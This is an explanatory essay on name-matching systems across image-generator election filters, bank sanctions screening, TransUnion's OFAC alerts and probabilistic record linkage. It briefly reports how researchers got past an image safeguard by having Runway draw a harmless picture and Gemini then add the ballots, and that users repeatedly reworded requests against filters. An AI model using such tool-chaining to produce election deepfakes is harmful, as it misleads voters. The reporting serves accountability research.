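OpenAI's DALL·E 3 automatically rewrote the user's prompt before making a picture, and usually removed politicians' names. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned 200 news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts and sent them to three platforms every week for 18 weeks, from August to November 2024. Every prompt contained a politician's name. After OpenAI's rewriting, only 1% still did, and most of those used "Vance" as a first name for an unspecified man.

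The rewriting may partly explain why ChatGPT did so much better than Midjourney in the June 2024 test, although ChatGPT could also refuse. It may also catch misspelled names that a blocklist would miss, because a language model that recognises a politician may also recognise a misspelling of the name. Kayser-Bril found that DALL·E described some little-known candidates as politicians even when the prompt did not mention politics. Neither study tested name variants, so this advantage over a blocklist is a guess.

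Users of the ordinary interface could not see the rewritten prompt. Someone who asked for a harmless portrait of a politician got a picture of a stranger and no explanation. A simple count of refusals leaves out such cases, though the result is much the same for the user.

Greene and colleagues also compared the original and rewritten prompts by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. The weekly average never fell below 0.92, which they take as a sign that the rewriting preserved the meaning. But the rewriting reliably removed the person's identity, so high similarity between two whole prompts is weak evidence that they concern the same person.

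The remaining refusals were inconsistent. OpenAI refused 17% of the requests, but when it refused one wording of a prompt, it refused a paraphrase only 25% of the time. StarryAI, the smallest of the three platforms, refused no requests. Across all three platforms, only three prompts were refused in every week of the study.

### Failed filters and changed policies

When a generator produces a picture of a politician, its filter may have failed, or the company may allow such pictures. Stability AI, the third platform in the study by Greene and colleagues, refused almost nothing until late October 2024. Its refusal rate jumped to about 64% two weeks before the election and fell back two weeks after it. During that period it refused 96% of the prompts about people on the two presidential tickets. When it refused one wording, it nearly always refused the paraphrase too, as one would expect from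 a rule that reacts to names. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in the company's published policy. Two tests run a week apart, the first in mid-October, would have suggested opposite conclusions about whether the company's filter worked.

The Tow Center's test in October 2025 captured a broader change of policy. It asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. CJR describes the results for five of them:

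| Tool | Public figures it was willing to show |
|---|---|
| Grok | All fifteen |
| Meta AI | All except Taylor Swift |
| ChatGPT | About half, including JD Vance and Kamala Harris |
| Gemini | Several, including Biden, Trump and Swift |
| Sora | Only people whose cameo the request tagged |

Most of these differences reflect decisions by the companies. Google's Gemini had been one of the most restrictive tools until an update that same month. OpenAI had loosened ChatGPT's rules earlier in 2025 and now expected public figures who did not want to appear to opt out through a form. It told CJR that it was stricter with Sora because realistic video and audio raise greater concerns about likeness and deception. A better list of spellings would not have changed the result in any of these cases. Spelling variants still matter for the opt-out form, however, because OpenAI must recognise each person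 who has opted out, whatever spelling or description a user chooses.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested six image generators in spring 2026 and again in October, shortly before the US midterm elections. All six produced fake election material in the spring. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one company had made real improvements by October. Two had become less strict and the others had changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

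The improvement came from a new policy at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that requests for images of election interference would now produce cartoons instead of realistic pictures. Google's Gemini, by contrast, no longer put a visible watermark on its images, though an invisible one remained. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make six months earlier, in April. An outsider cannot tell whether Meta had relaxed a rule or its filter had missed the request.

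The Brennan Center's examples show invented people, staged scenes and forged documents. A name rule would have stopped few of them, because the deception did not depend on a famous face. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) also describes how two tools together undid a safeguard. When asked for a picture of somebody tampering with postal ballots, Runway drew ordinary letters instead. The researchers then gave that picture to Gemini, which added the ballots. Runway could not have prevented this by checking its output, because the picture it produced was harmless.

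A week after OpenAI announced the cartoons, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator had produced pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The figure for ChatGPT in the June 2024 test was 3.3%. The two tests used different requests and different politicians, and between them OpenAI had replaced its image model and stopped excluding public figures by default. The increase therefore doesn't show whether its filters had become worse at recognising names, or by how much.

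## Sanctions screening: a missed customer and a test of name variants

Outsiders have to guess how OpenAI, Microsoft and Midjourney match names, but far more is public about how banks do it. The law requires banks to check every customer against government lists of sanctioned people and companies, and most use software. Anyone can download the lists, so a supervisor or researcher can test a screening system against them. When a bank misses somebody, the regulator may publicly explain in detail what went wrong. However, *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a benchmark for comparing sanctions records, notes that data on individual matches usually stay private.

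Banks use the same string measures that worked poorly on Tchaikovsky's name. The search tool of OFAC, the US sanctions office, combines edit distance, Jaro-Winkler similarity and a sound-based method, according to the Federal Reserve staff paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025). Banks also compare dates of birth, which customer records and sanctions list entries normally include. Deciding whether two records describe the same person or company is called record linkage.

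A firm that misses a sanctioned customer can be fined, while a false alarm takes up staff time and can delay a payment or harm the customer. Nearly all alerts are false. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found that 95% of firms that screen their customers had found no true matches among them since 2022.

### The customer Bank of Scotland missed

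On 6 February 2023, a man under UK sanctions opened a current account at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland, using a British passport with a different spelling of his name from the one on the sanctions list. According to *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), the penalty notice from Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the passport version had one changed letter and one extra letter in the forename, no middle name, and one changed letter in the surname. The changed letters were common alternatives for writing Russian names in English. The bank's sanctions screening raised no alert.

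OFSI did not name the man or print either spelling. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *UK's OFSI Imposes £160,000 Penalty on Bank of Scotland*, identifies him as Dmitrii Ovsyannikov, a former governor of Sevastopol in Russian-annexed Crimea. When the NCA (2025), Britain's National Crime Agency, announced his conviction for circumventing sanctions, its press release used three Latin spellings of the family's surname. It called him Ovsiannikov, quoted a prosecutor who called him Ovsyannikov, and gave his brother's surname as Owsjanikow.

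The BBC's *Former Putin-appointed governor jailed for breaching UK sanctions* reports that the passport was genuine and that he was entitled to it because his father was born in Britain. The jury found him guilty on six counts but could not agree on a seventh, that he had deliberately avoided sanctions by opening the account. The case therefore shows that an ordinary official document can contain a variant that a bank's software misses, but it is poor evidence about people who disguise their names.

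Bank of Scotland also used a commercial list to check for politically exposed persons, people whose public office creates a risk of corruption. That list contained the passport spelling, and the check produced an alert on 7 February, one day after the account opened. The sanctions check did not use a commercial list. OFSI concluded that the bank might have identified the customer with either software that treated the alternative transliterations of Russian letters as equivalent or a list that had more spellings.

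Staff did not start reviewing the alert until 20 February. They searched for press coverage and found that the customer had been sanctioned, but wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had removed him from their lists. Only the EU had done so, earlier that month. The bank had not explicitly told reviewers to pass every possible sanctions connection to a specialist team, and the account stayed open. On 24 February, an investigation of a related account identified him.

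By then the bank had processed 24 payments worth £77,383. Four of them brought £76,000 into the account, £75,000 of it after the review had begun. The spelling problem had caused the name match to fail two weeks before 20 February, so the bank depended on a second check. A person got that check wrong, and a correct decision on 20 February would have kept most of the money out.

OFSI fined the bank £160,000 in November 2025. The fine would have been £320,000, but OFSI halved it because the bank's parent company, Lloyds Banking Group, had reported the breach promptly. OFSI published the details on 26 January 2026, according to the web page for its *Penalty for breach of financial sanctions, Bank of Scotland* (2026).

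### What regulators expect, and what their tests found

In *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), OFSI tells firms to ask whether their screening "can cope with spelling and transliteration variants". It says firms with enough exposure to sanctions should consider using commercial lists as well as the government's. OFSI also expects staff to know when and how to escalate a suspicion, and wants firms to keep training current. It asks firms to report suspected breaches as soon as practicable, even before they have all the facts.

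OFSI's advice does not set a minimum recall, specify which romanisations of Russian or Arabic a system must handle, or require anyone to buy a commercial list. Yet OFSI counted the lack of such a list against Bank of Scotland, partly because the bank already had the missing spelling.

Self-reporting matters for measuring misses because a missed customer triggers no alert. Since OFSI changed its rules in February 2026, a firm can get at most 30% off its penalty for voluntary disclosure and cooperation, down from 50% for disclosure. Other discounts can bring the total reduction to 70%. The law firm WilmerHale warns in its *UK Financial Sanctions Compliance and Enforcement Update* (2026) that higher penalties and lower discounts may discourage companies from coming forward, in which case fewer cases like this one would become public.

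Supervisors can also test banks' systems for misses. In its *Thematic review concerning sanctions screening* (2026), Finland's supervisor, FIN-FSA, gave 17 banks and payment firms two sets of listed names, one exactly as written on the lists and the other with small changes such as a missing or replaced letter. Most firms did well on the exact names, though four did poorly. On the altered names, only seven did well when screening customers and only five when screening transactions. The Swedish supervisor, FI, tested 19 banks, and none of their systems identified every name on the lists.

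The FCA ran similar tests in Britain. It reports that 90% of alerts correctly identified the sanctioned party when names matched exactly, and 75% when the spelling differed slightly. These figures are hard to compare with other results because it is unclear whether they measure precision or recall. A share of alerts would normally be precision, but the FCA presents the figures as a measure of how well firms find listed names, which suggests recall.

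The FCA also found failures unrelated to foreign spelling. A title such as "Dr" could lower the similarity score below the threshold. Some systems skipped one-word names by default, and some long names exceeded a character limit and failed without raising an alert. Several firms had to ask their software supplier why such names had not matched.

Citibank's London branch had a comparable problem with a company name. The sanctions list contained "Sovcomflot", a Russian shipping company, while the bank's records contained "PAO Sovcomflot", with the Russian abbreviation for a type of public company. Because of this difference, the screening software did not match the names and raised no alert. According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) on Citibank, this and delays in manual work led to 328 forbidden transactions worth about £5.4 million. They were part of a larger case for which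 OFSI fined the branch £4.7 million in August 2026.

Citibank had problems with too many alerts as well as too few. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments sanctioned so many people and companies that staff couldn't keep up with the possible matches, and some waited several weeks for review. Meanwhile, the bank continued to process payments for companies it should have restricted. False alarms can cause misses if they delay the review of true matches, so a bank that makes its matching more tolerant also needs to consider who will review the extra alerts.

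### An experiment with six kinds of variant

Supervisors' tests show that altered names cause trouble, but the tests do not separate typing errors from transliterations. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026), published in November, reports an experiment that does. Huyut works for a Turkish bank, and the experiment concerns how foreign names appear in Turkish records.

The watch list consisted of 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU sanctions lists, all with a date of birth and at least one name in Latin letters. Because some people were on both lists, the entries covered about 5,300 individuals. Huyut then generated 12,200 artificial customers. Of these, 1,200 were listed people, 200 for each of six name conditions:

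- the main name exactly as listed
- an alias that was also on the list
- a Turkish spelling of a name of Arabic origin
- a Turkish romanisation of a name written in Cyrillic
- a changed word order or a missing middle name
- one or two typing errors

The other 11,000 customers were innocent. Some were namesakes born at least five years before or after the listed person. Others had the listed person's date of birth and a similar-looking but different family name. The rest had common Turkish names, or names recombined from the list, with random dates of birth.

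The screening software first converted the names to lower case, replaced accented letters with plain ones and removed punctuation. It then compared each customer's name with every Latin name on the list using a measure called token-set similarity, which runs from 0 to 100, and raised an alert at 85 or above. The measure splits names into words and ignores their order. If every word of the shorter name also appears in the longer one, the score is 100. "Tchaikovsky, Pyotr" therefore scores 100 against "Pyotr Ilyich Tchaikovsky", but so would a customer recorded only as "Pyotr".

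For words that do not match exactly, the measure finds the longest sequence of letters that occurs in the same order in both strings, doubles its length and divides by the combined length of the strings. That calculation alone would give "Sovcomflot" and "PAO Sovcomflot" a score of 83, just below the threshold, but the whole-word rule raises the score to 100.

Huyut also tested adding a second method to the first. A language model called BGE-M3 converted all the names, including those in Cyrillic or Arabic script, into embeddings. The software looked up the three list entries closest to each customer's name and added an alert for any that exceeded a similarity threshold and had not already triggered one. The table gives the recall of each method, counting only alerts on the right person.

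| Name condition | Letter comparison | With embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 100% | 100% |
| Listed alias | 100% | 100% |
| Changed order or dropped part | 100% | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish romanisation of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic name | 69% | 74% |
| All 1,200 listed customers | 93.1% | 94.9% |

Typing errors, the easiest variant for a supervisor to produce for a test, caused almost no missed matches. Transliterations were much harder to match, and results differed greatly between the two kinds. A bank that tested its system only with misspelled names might report a recall of 99% and still miss nearly a third of the listed people whose Arabic names appear in its customer records with Turkish spellings.

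Huyut's example of such a spelling is Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Three parts of a name become one word and some letters change, so the software has no whole word to match. The letter comparison alone gives the two forms a score below 80. Other parts of a person's name can raise or lower the total, but the example shows why tolerating a few wrong letters does not help much here.

The test's design helps explain the three perfect scores. The software was bound to find exact names, and it found aliases because the list already contained them. The experiment doesn't show whether it would catch a nickname that no list includes, the kind that got past Microsoft Designer's filter. Token-set similarity is also designed to handle changed word order and missing words, so another measure might do worse on those. Huyut tested each kind of variant separately, but in the Bank of Scotland case the middle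 name was missing and both remaining names were changed.

Every customer was artificial, and a program generated the variants by fixed rules. Real records also contain errors that those rules don't cover. The test did not include anyone trying to evade the screening. Such a person can choose among spellings and try again at another bank, much as 4chan users kept trying words on image generators. The 69% is therefore an estimate for customers who use a normal Turkish spelling. That group had only 200 customers, so the uncertainty from chance alone is a range of roughly 62% to 75%.

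### The price of the extra matches

Adding embeddings caught 10 more people with Turkish spellings of Arabic names, 11 more with romanised Cyrillic names and one more with typing errors in the name. This raised the number of listed people found from 1,117 to 1,139.

The number of innocent customers with at least one alert also rose. Huyut reports an increase from 135.5 to 176.6 per 1,000 customers screened. For 12,200 customers, that is 1,653 innocent people before and about 2,155 after. The embeddings therefore flagged about 500 more innocent customers and 22 more listed ones, or about 23 additional innocent customers for each additional listed one. These totals exclude a small number of customers for whom the bank's policy gave no clear answer.

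| | Letter comparison | With embeddings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed people found | 1,117 | 1,139 | +22 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 1,653 | about 2,155 | about +500 |
| Precision, counted by customer | 40% | 35% | −5 points |

Precision would be far lower in a real bank, because almost a tenth of the test customers were listed people and many of the others were created to resemble someone on the list. The threshold for the embeddings is a better guide to how many extra alerts a bank would have to handle. Huyut set it in a smaller trial run, choosing the lowest value at which ordinary customers received, on average, no more than one extra alert for every ten people. At that setting, a bank with a million similar customers could get up to 100,000 extra alerts and might find no additional true matches.

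The embeddings helped more with Cyrillic names than with Arabic ones. They found 11 of the 19 people with Cyrillic names whom letter comparison had missed, but only 10 of the 62 with Arabic names. Huyut notes that list entries for people with Cyrillic names often include the original script, which gives the embedding model something else to compare. If that contributed to the gain, the result depended partly on the quality of the list, as it did at Bank of Scotland.

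Embeddings found those 22 people, but Huyut kept the letter-comparison threshold at 85 throughout. Lowering it to 80 would also have caught more variants and raised more false alarms, so it remains unclear which option finds more people for the same number of alerts. A table of equivalent spellings for common Arabic names might be better than either.

### Using language models to clear the alerts

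A bank may be able to accept many false alarms if it has a cheap and reliable way of dismissing them. Allen and Hatfield found that, compared with the best string measure, large language models reduced false alarms by 92% and increased detection by 11% on average. But they tested only the names of organisations and street addresses, leaving out the names of individuals because the US list contains so many phonetic transliterations of them. The models were also more than 10,000 times slower than string matching, so Allen and Hatfield propose using them only for doubtful cases.

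Huyut tested such a second stage on individuals. Each of three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, received a customer's name, date of birth and nationality, the full list entry, and a written policy of 291 words. The policy let a model dismiss an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was not the listed person. Such evidence could be a conflicting date of birth or a truly different name. The policy excluded slips in the date, such as a swapped day and month, and names that differed only by transliteration, word order or a dropped part. The model had to assess the name and the date separately before deciding.

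For comparison, Huyut wrote a simple rule that applied the date part of the policy exactly and otherwise passed the alert to an investigator. The results below are for alerts from letter comparison alone, after correcting a data error described later.

| Method | Innocent customers sent to an investigator, of 1,653 | Listed people wrongly dismissed, of 1,097 |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 298 | 0 |
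| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 206 | 21 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 86 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7 | 17 |

The date rule cleared 82% of the innocent customers without dismissing any listed people, which is a strong argument for using information other than the name. However, the test favoured the rule, because every customer had a date of birth and Huyut set each namesake's at least five years from the listed person's. The FCA found that real banks' records sometimes contain no date of birth or only a placeholder. A stricter rule requiring an identical date missed about half the listed people, because their recorded dates were slightly different.

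The date rule could not clear 298 people, including the customers whose date of birth matched the sanctions list but whose family name was different. Their names were similar enough to trigger an alert, and the rule had no other way of judging names. The language models often distinguished these surnames, as edit distance and Jaro-Winkler had failed to do with Tschaikowski and Chaikivskyi. Gemma cleared all but seven of the innocent customers.

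But each model also wrongly dismissed about 2% of the listed people. DeepSeek's errors came mostly from treating small date discrepancies as conflicts, which the policy expressly prohibited. Gemma's came mostly from treating reordered or mistyped names as different names, so it missed people whom plain letter comparison had easily found. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen correctly described the name as a variant and the date as compatible but still dismissed the alert, so a supervisor who read only its explanation would have found nothing wrong.

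Huyut first reached a more favourable conclusion about safety. Before running the experiment, he registered a test of whether each model's miss rate was at most two percentage points worse than the date rule's. All three models passed. He then noticed that the rule had missed some listed people, which should have been impossible because no listed customer was supposed to have a conflicting date of birth. When the program that generated the customers altered a day near the end of a month, it sometimes mistakenly substituted the 18th, and the policy treats so large a change as a conflict.

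The fault affected 21 customers. The rule had dismissed them correctly under the policy, but the analysis counted those decisions as misses. The models had mostly passed them to an investigator, against the policy, and the analysis counted those decisions as correct. Without these customers, the rule missed nobody, and the statistical uncertainty around each model's result extended beyond the two-point limit, so the experiment no longer showed that the models were safe enough by the standard Huyut had set. He did not regenerate the faulty records or rerun the models, so their performance on a corrected set is unknown.

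Whether embeddings are worth adding also depends on the second stage. The date rule passed on an alert only if the letter comparison had scored at least 85, so it discarded nearly all the people whom only the embeddings had found. With that rule, adding embeddings raised the number of listed people who reached an investigator from 1,097 to 1,099. The language models kept most of the people the embeddings had added, but wrongly dismissed about as many listed people. As a result, embeddings with a language model found roughly as many listed people as letter comparison with the date rule. The main benefit of this combination was a smaller workload, especially with Gemma.

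Huyut suggests, but did not test, having a fixed rule compare the dates and the model judge only the name. A difference in names would be enough to dismiss an alert only if the model was confident and the customer's name was not a near-transliteration of the listed one. An automatic check could catch decisions that contradict the model's assessment, as Qwen's did. Huyut used three models of moderate size with extended reasoning switched off, so larger models might also make fewer mistakes.

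These changes would not help the listed people for whom the first stage raised no alert. Letter comparison missed 83 of the 1,200, and 62 of those had Turkish spellings of Arabic names. The least accurate of the three models wrongly dismissed only 24, so most of the misses happened before any model or investigator saw the customer's name.

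## TransUnion's terrorist alerts: matching on names alone

A company that worries only about missing listed people can match names loosely and leave its customers to sort out the results. TransUnion, one of the three largest credit bureaus in the United States, did this for about a decade. It marked thousands of credit reports with a warning that the person's name matched one on OFAC's sanctions list, which includes terrorists and drug traffickers. When some of the people it had flagged sued, the company could not show that any alert had been correct.

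TransUnion introduced the alerts in 2002 as an optional extra for businesses that buy credit reports. These businesses are forbidden to deal with anyone on the list and risk heavy fines if they do. When a car dealer or landlord ordered a report with the extra, software from another company, Accuity, compared the customer's first and last names with those on the list. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, described the method in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020). Identical or similar names counted as a match, so "Cortez" matched "Cortes". The software ignored middle names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers.

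TransUnion had the data for a better comparison. Before it added a tax lien or a bankruptcy to someone's report, it required at least one identifier besides the name, such as an address or a date of birth. It did not require this for the sanctions alerts because it decided that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", did not cover alerts based on a list that Accuity stored.

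### Sandra Cortez and the first verdict

The theory failed in a case about a woman whose surname differed from a listed one by a single letter. Sandra Cortez, born in Chicago in 1944, went to a Colorado dealership in March 2005 to buy a car. She had a very good credit score, but her report carried alerts for Sandra Cortes Quintero, who was born in 1971. According to the Third Circuit's *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2010), the finance manager had never seen such an alert and told her he would have to check with the FBI. She waited for hours. That evening the dealership decided she was "probably" not the listed person and let her have the car.

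Cortez contacted TransUnion four times to have the alerts removed. The company replied that her report contained none, which was true only of the version it sent to consumers. The alerts still appeared on the report a landlord ordered in June 2006.

Cortez's name differed from the listed one by a changed letter and a missing second surname. The name of the customer whom Bank of Scotland failed to recognise had similar differences, but he was the man on the list, while Cortez and the listed woman were different people born 27 years apart. A rule loose enough to catch him would probably also flag Cortez unless it used information other than the name.

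In 2007 a jury found that TransUnion had negligently failed to follow reasonable procedures. It awarded Cortez $50,000 in damages and $750,000 in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $100,000. The appeals court upheld the result in August 2010 and called TransUnion's failure to compare dates of birth, at least where it had them, "reprehensible".

### A tenfold drop in false alarms

TransUnion's main changes that November were to reword the alert from "match" to "potential match" and to require that first and last names match exactly. Neither change involved dates of birth. The Ninth Circuit reported that, with these and some other software adjustments, the false-positive rate fell from about 5% to about 0.5%.

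Few companies have published figures on how many false matches a working system produces by accepting similar spellings. If the false-positive rate has its usual meaning here, the share of innocent people flagged fell from one in 20 to one in 200. But the other adjustments may account for some of the improvement, and the court did not estimate how many listed people the stricter matching would miss. Huyut's results suggest that an exact comparison would miss many of those whose names had been transliterated.

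One in 200 is still a high rate for a list that very few credit applicants are on. The stricter rule required an exact match on first and last names but ignored the rest of the full name, and it flagged the next person to sue.

### Sergio Ramirez

On 27 February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law. After they chose a car and agreed on a price, the salesman ran a credit check and told Ramirez he was on a "terrorist list". His wife had to buy the car in her own name.

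The alert named two men, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, whose year of birth was listed only as "196*". The same report gave Ramirez's middle initial as L and his year of birth as 1976, so even the incomplete year was enough to rule him out as the second man. Two other companies, Experian and DealerTrack, checked him against the list that month and correctly reported that he was not on it.

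Ramirez phoned TransUnion, which repeatedly told him that his report had no alert. The company then sent him a copy of the report without the alert. In a separate letter a day later, it called him a potential match but did not explain how to dispute this. He cancelled a family holiday in Mexico because he worried about what might happen at the border. TransUnion removed the alert after he consulted a lawyer and wrote to the company.

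TransUnion had kept Cortez's alerts in place despite her complaints, but according to evidence at Ramirez's trial, it reviewed each disputed alert by hand and removed it. It could evidently tell people apart when someone checked. The company argued that its customers had asked for name-only matches, which implies that the customers were supposed to do the checking. A bank has staff to investigate alerts, but a car salesman who fears a fine and has other buyers waiting can refuse the sale. The salesman in Ramirez's case declined to take any further steps, even though he had the birth years in front of him, so an alert that TransUnion sold as a prompt to check led to a refusal.

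### How many people, and how many true matches

Ramirez sued on behalf of everyone who had asked TransUnion for a copy of their report between January and July 2011 and had received a similar letter. There were 8,185 of them, including him. During those seven months, TransUnion had sent 1,853 of these people's reports to businesses that might give them credit. It had not sent the other 6,332 people's reports to any business.

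TransUnion must have wrongly flagged more than 8,185 people. That figure includes only those who asked for a copy of their credit file over seven months, after the company had already tightened its matching, and the product had been on sale since 2002.

The Ninth Circuit counted thousands of false positives over more than a decade and "not a single known actual match". There may have been one, since a lender who correctly turned away a listed person may not have told TransUnion. But the absence of known matches is roughly what one would expect from the low base rate, and the company had good reason to produce an example in court. The record also doesn't show what share of listed people the alerts caught, so there is no evidence that loose matching achieved its intended purpose.

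### What the courts decided

In 2017 a jury found that TransUnion had wilfully failed to use reasonable procedures and had broken two rules about what it must tell consumers. It awarded each member of the class $984.22 in damages and $6,353.08 as punishment, more than $60 million in all. The Ninth Circuit upheld the findings but reduced the total to about $40 million.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four. The Court assumed that TransUnion had broken the accuracy rule, without deciding whether the matching was sound, and asked which of the 8,185 people had standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court. Standing requires a concrete harm. The Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses had suffered one, because a false label that reaches somebody else resembles defamation. It found no such harm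 to the other 6,332, whose reports had not gone to businesses, and compared their files to an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer.

TransUnion also argued that "potential match" was literally true. The majority answered that being called a potential terrorist does much the same harm as being called a terrorist. This matters for designers of name rules, who may try to deal with an unreliable match by wording the message more cautiously. The trial judge had likewise held in 2017 that the law requires more than the possibility of accuracy. The plaintiff in a later lawsuit over the alerts, *Al Shaikli v. Trans Union LLC*, quotes that passage against the company.

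Four justices thought the whole class could sue. Justice Thomas pointed out that nearly a quarter of the reports had reached potential creditors in only seven months. Justice Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one. The Court was deciding the narrower question of who could claim damages. Whichever side was right, all 8,185 alerts count as errors when measuring how well the matching worked.

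### Later changes to the product and the rules

TransUnion matched people on first and last names alone until 2013, when Accuity's improvements to the software came into use. In November 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees credit reporting, advised the whole industry in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* that matching on identical or similar first and last names alone is not a reasonable procedure. The CFPB withdrew this opinion on 12 May 2025, but the withdrawal did not change the Fair Credit Reporting Act or the appeals court's ruling in favour of Cortez. The CFPB's *Statement Regarding the Advisory Opinion to Curb False Identity Matching* (2021) had described the opinion as a restatement of what courts had repeatedly held.

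According to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB affirms name-only matching practices violate FCRA* (2021), the opinion also said that mistaken identity is more likely among Hispanic, Black and Asian people, because they have a less diverse range of surnames. A brief that UC Berkeley (2021) submitted to the Supreme Court made a similar argument and added that a marked report may be especially harmful to people who are not US citizens. The same would apply to a chatbot's blocklist, where an entry for somebody called Li or Ramirez will block far more other people who share the name than an entry for somebody called Zittrain.

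### What a second identifier buys

Each spelling variant that a rule accepts also matches people who actually have that name. Checking a second identifier, such as date of birth, removes most of them. Suppose that 1,000 innocent adults share a listed person's first and last names, with dates of birth spread evenly over 60 years, and that accepting similar spellings makes the group ten times as large, in line with TransUnion's two rates. The table shows how many innocent people each rule would flag.

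| What the rule compares | Exact names only | Similar names too |
|---|---|---|
| Name alone | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Name, and year of birth to within one year | 50 | 500 |
| Name and full date of birth | about 0.05 | about 0.5 |

When the loose rule also checks an approximate year of birth, it flags half as many innocent people as the strict rule does on names alone, and it still catches the variants. The numbers are invented, and real namesakes cluster by age because first names go in and out of fashion. But the gap is large enough to remain even if the assumptions are considerably off. Using the full date of birth appears to work even better, but requiring it to match would bring back misses, as it did in Huyut's test. Record linkage therefore usually weighs several imperfect fields together.

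A chatbot is in a worse position than TransUnion, which had dates of birth but did not use them, because a request may identify a person only by name. Some requests include another detail, such as a profession or a town, but the rule can use it only if the blocklist also records that detail and the software can recognise it in ordinary prose. The company would also have to keep more personal data about the people it protects, some of whom asked for protection because they wanted it to hold less.

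### Is a false alarm cheaper in a chatbot?

One can object that this matters little for a chatbot. A user who is refused loses a minute, rewords the request or tries another service, and nobody else finds out. On the Supreme Court's reasoning, that is closer to the letter left in the drawer than to the terrorist alert sent to the car dealer. If a false alarm does so little harm, a maker can reasonably accept a great many of them to prevent one serious defamation.

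This is right for someone with a passing interest in a blocked name, but much less convincing for people who have that name. The system refuses them whenever they ask for help with a CV, a letter or a form, and rewording the request doesn't help because these documents need their name. The harm may be small when averaged over all users, but a few namesakes bear most of it.

The objection also fails when something other than the user acts on the refusal. If an employer uses a language model to summarise job applications and it stops at one applicant's name, that applicant may be left out without anyone having decided to reject them. The dealership could read Cortez's alert, look up the list and reverse its decision, but a program that receives only an error message has nothing to look up. If the model's maker counts refusals against an account, someone who shares a blocked name could also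 lose access for typing their own name.

A mistaken match may also be harder to correct in ChatGPT than it was at TransUnion. Cortez's written disputes to TransUnion failed, but a person who obtained the lender's version of the report could at least see which listed names had caused the alert, and Ramirez got his alert removed by writing to the company. ChatGPT's users saw only that it was unable to produce a response, with no entry to dispute and no sign that their name was the reason.

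## Record linkage on sanctions data: rules compared with language models

TransUnion could have cleared most of the people it flagged by also comparing dates of birth. But clerks mistype dates as well as names, and strangers sometimes share a birthday, so a system that compares several fields must decide how much each agreement or disagreement counts. *A Theory for Record Linkage*, published in 1969 by Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's statistical office, gives a method for this that much linkage software still uses. The same method can be used to calculate how strong the evidence from a name is by itself.

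### Weighing each field

The method needs two probabilities for every field. The first, *m*, is the chance that two records of the same person agree on the field. It is below 1 because records contain errors and people change their names and addresses. The second, *u*, is the chance that records of two different people agree by coincidence. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's linkage software Splink, uses dates of birth as an example. If 2% of true matches have conflicting dates because of errors, *m* is 0.98. If dates of birth are spread evenly over about 30 years, *u* is about 0.0001.

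A field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the total, and a field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each point added to the total doubles the odds that the records describe the same person, and each point subtracted halves them. A missing field adds nothing. The total also includes the prior odds, which are the odds of a match before anyone has compared the records.

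Suppose a bank with about a million customers compares one of them with a person on a sanctions list. The given name and date of birth match, but two offices transliterated the surname differently.

| Evidence | *m* | *u* | Odds multiplied by | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given name agrees | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | +6.49 |
| Surname disagrees | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.30 | −1.74 |
| Date of birth agrees | 0.95 | 0.00005 | 19,000 | +14.21 |
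| Prior odds of one in a million | | | 0.000001 | −19.93 |
| Total | | | 0.51 | about −1 |

Odds of 0.51 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.51/1.51, or 34%. Without the date of birth, the probability is about one in 37,000.

The surname lowers the odds of a match so much because the comparison has only two outcomes, agreement and disagreement, so a variant transliteration counts the same as a completely different name. Fellegi and Sunter's framework also allows intermediate results, such as two surnames with the same sound code. Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic record linkage*, suggest using edit distance to measure partial agreement. If 20% of true matches and 1% of pairs of strangers have similar but not identical surnames, a similar surname multiplies the odds by 20 instead of reducing them.

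| How the surname compares | Probability with a matching date of birth | Probability on names alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same spelling | 99.9% | 6% |
| Similar spelling, treated as partial agreement | 97% | 0.2% |
| Similar spelling, treated as disagreement | 34% | 0.003% |

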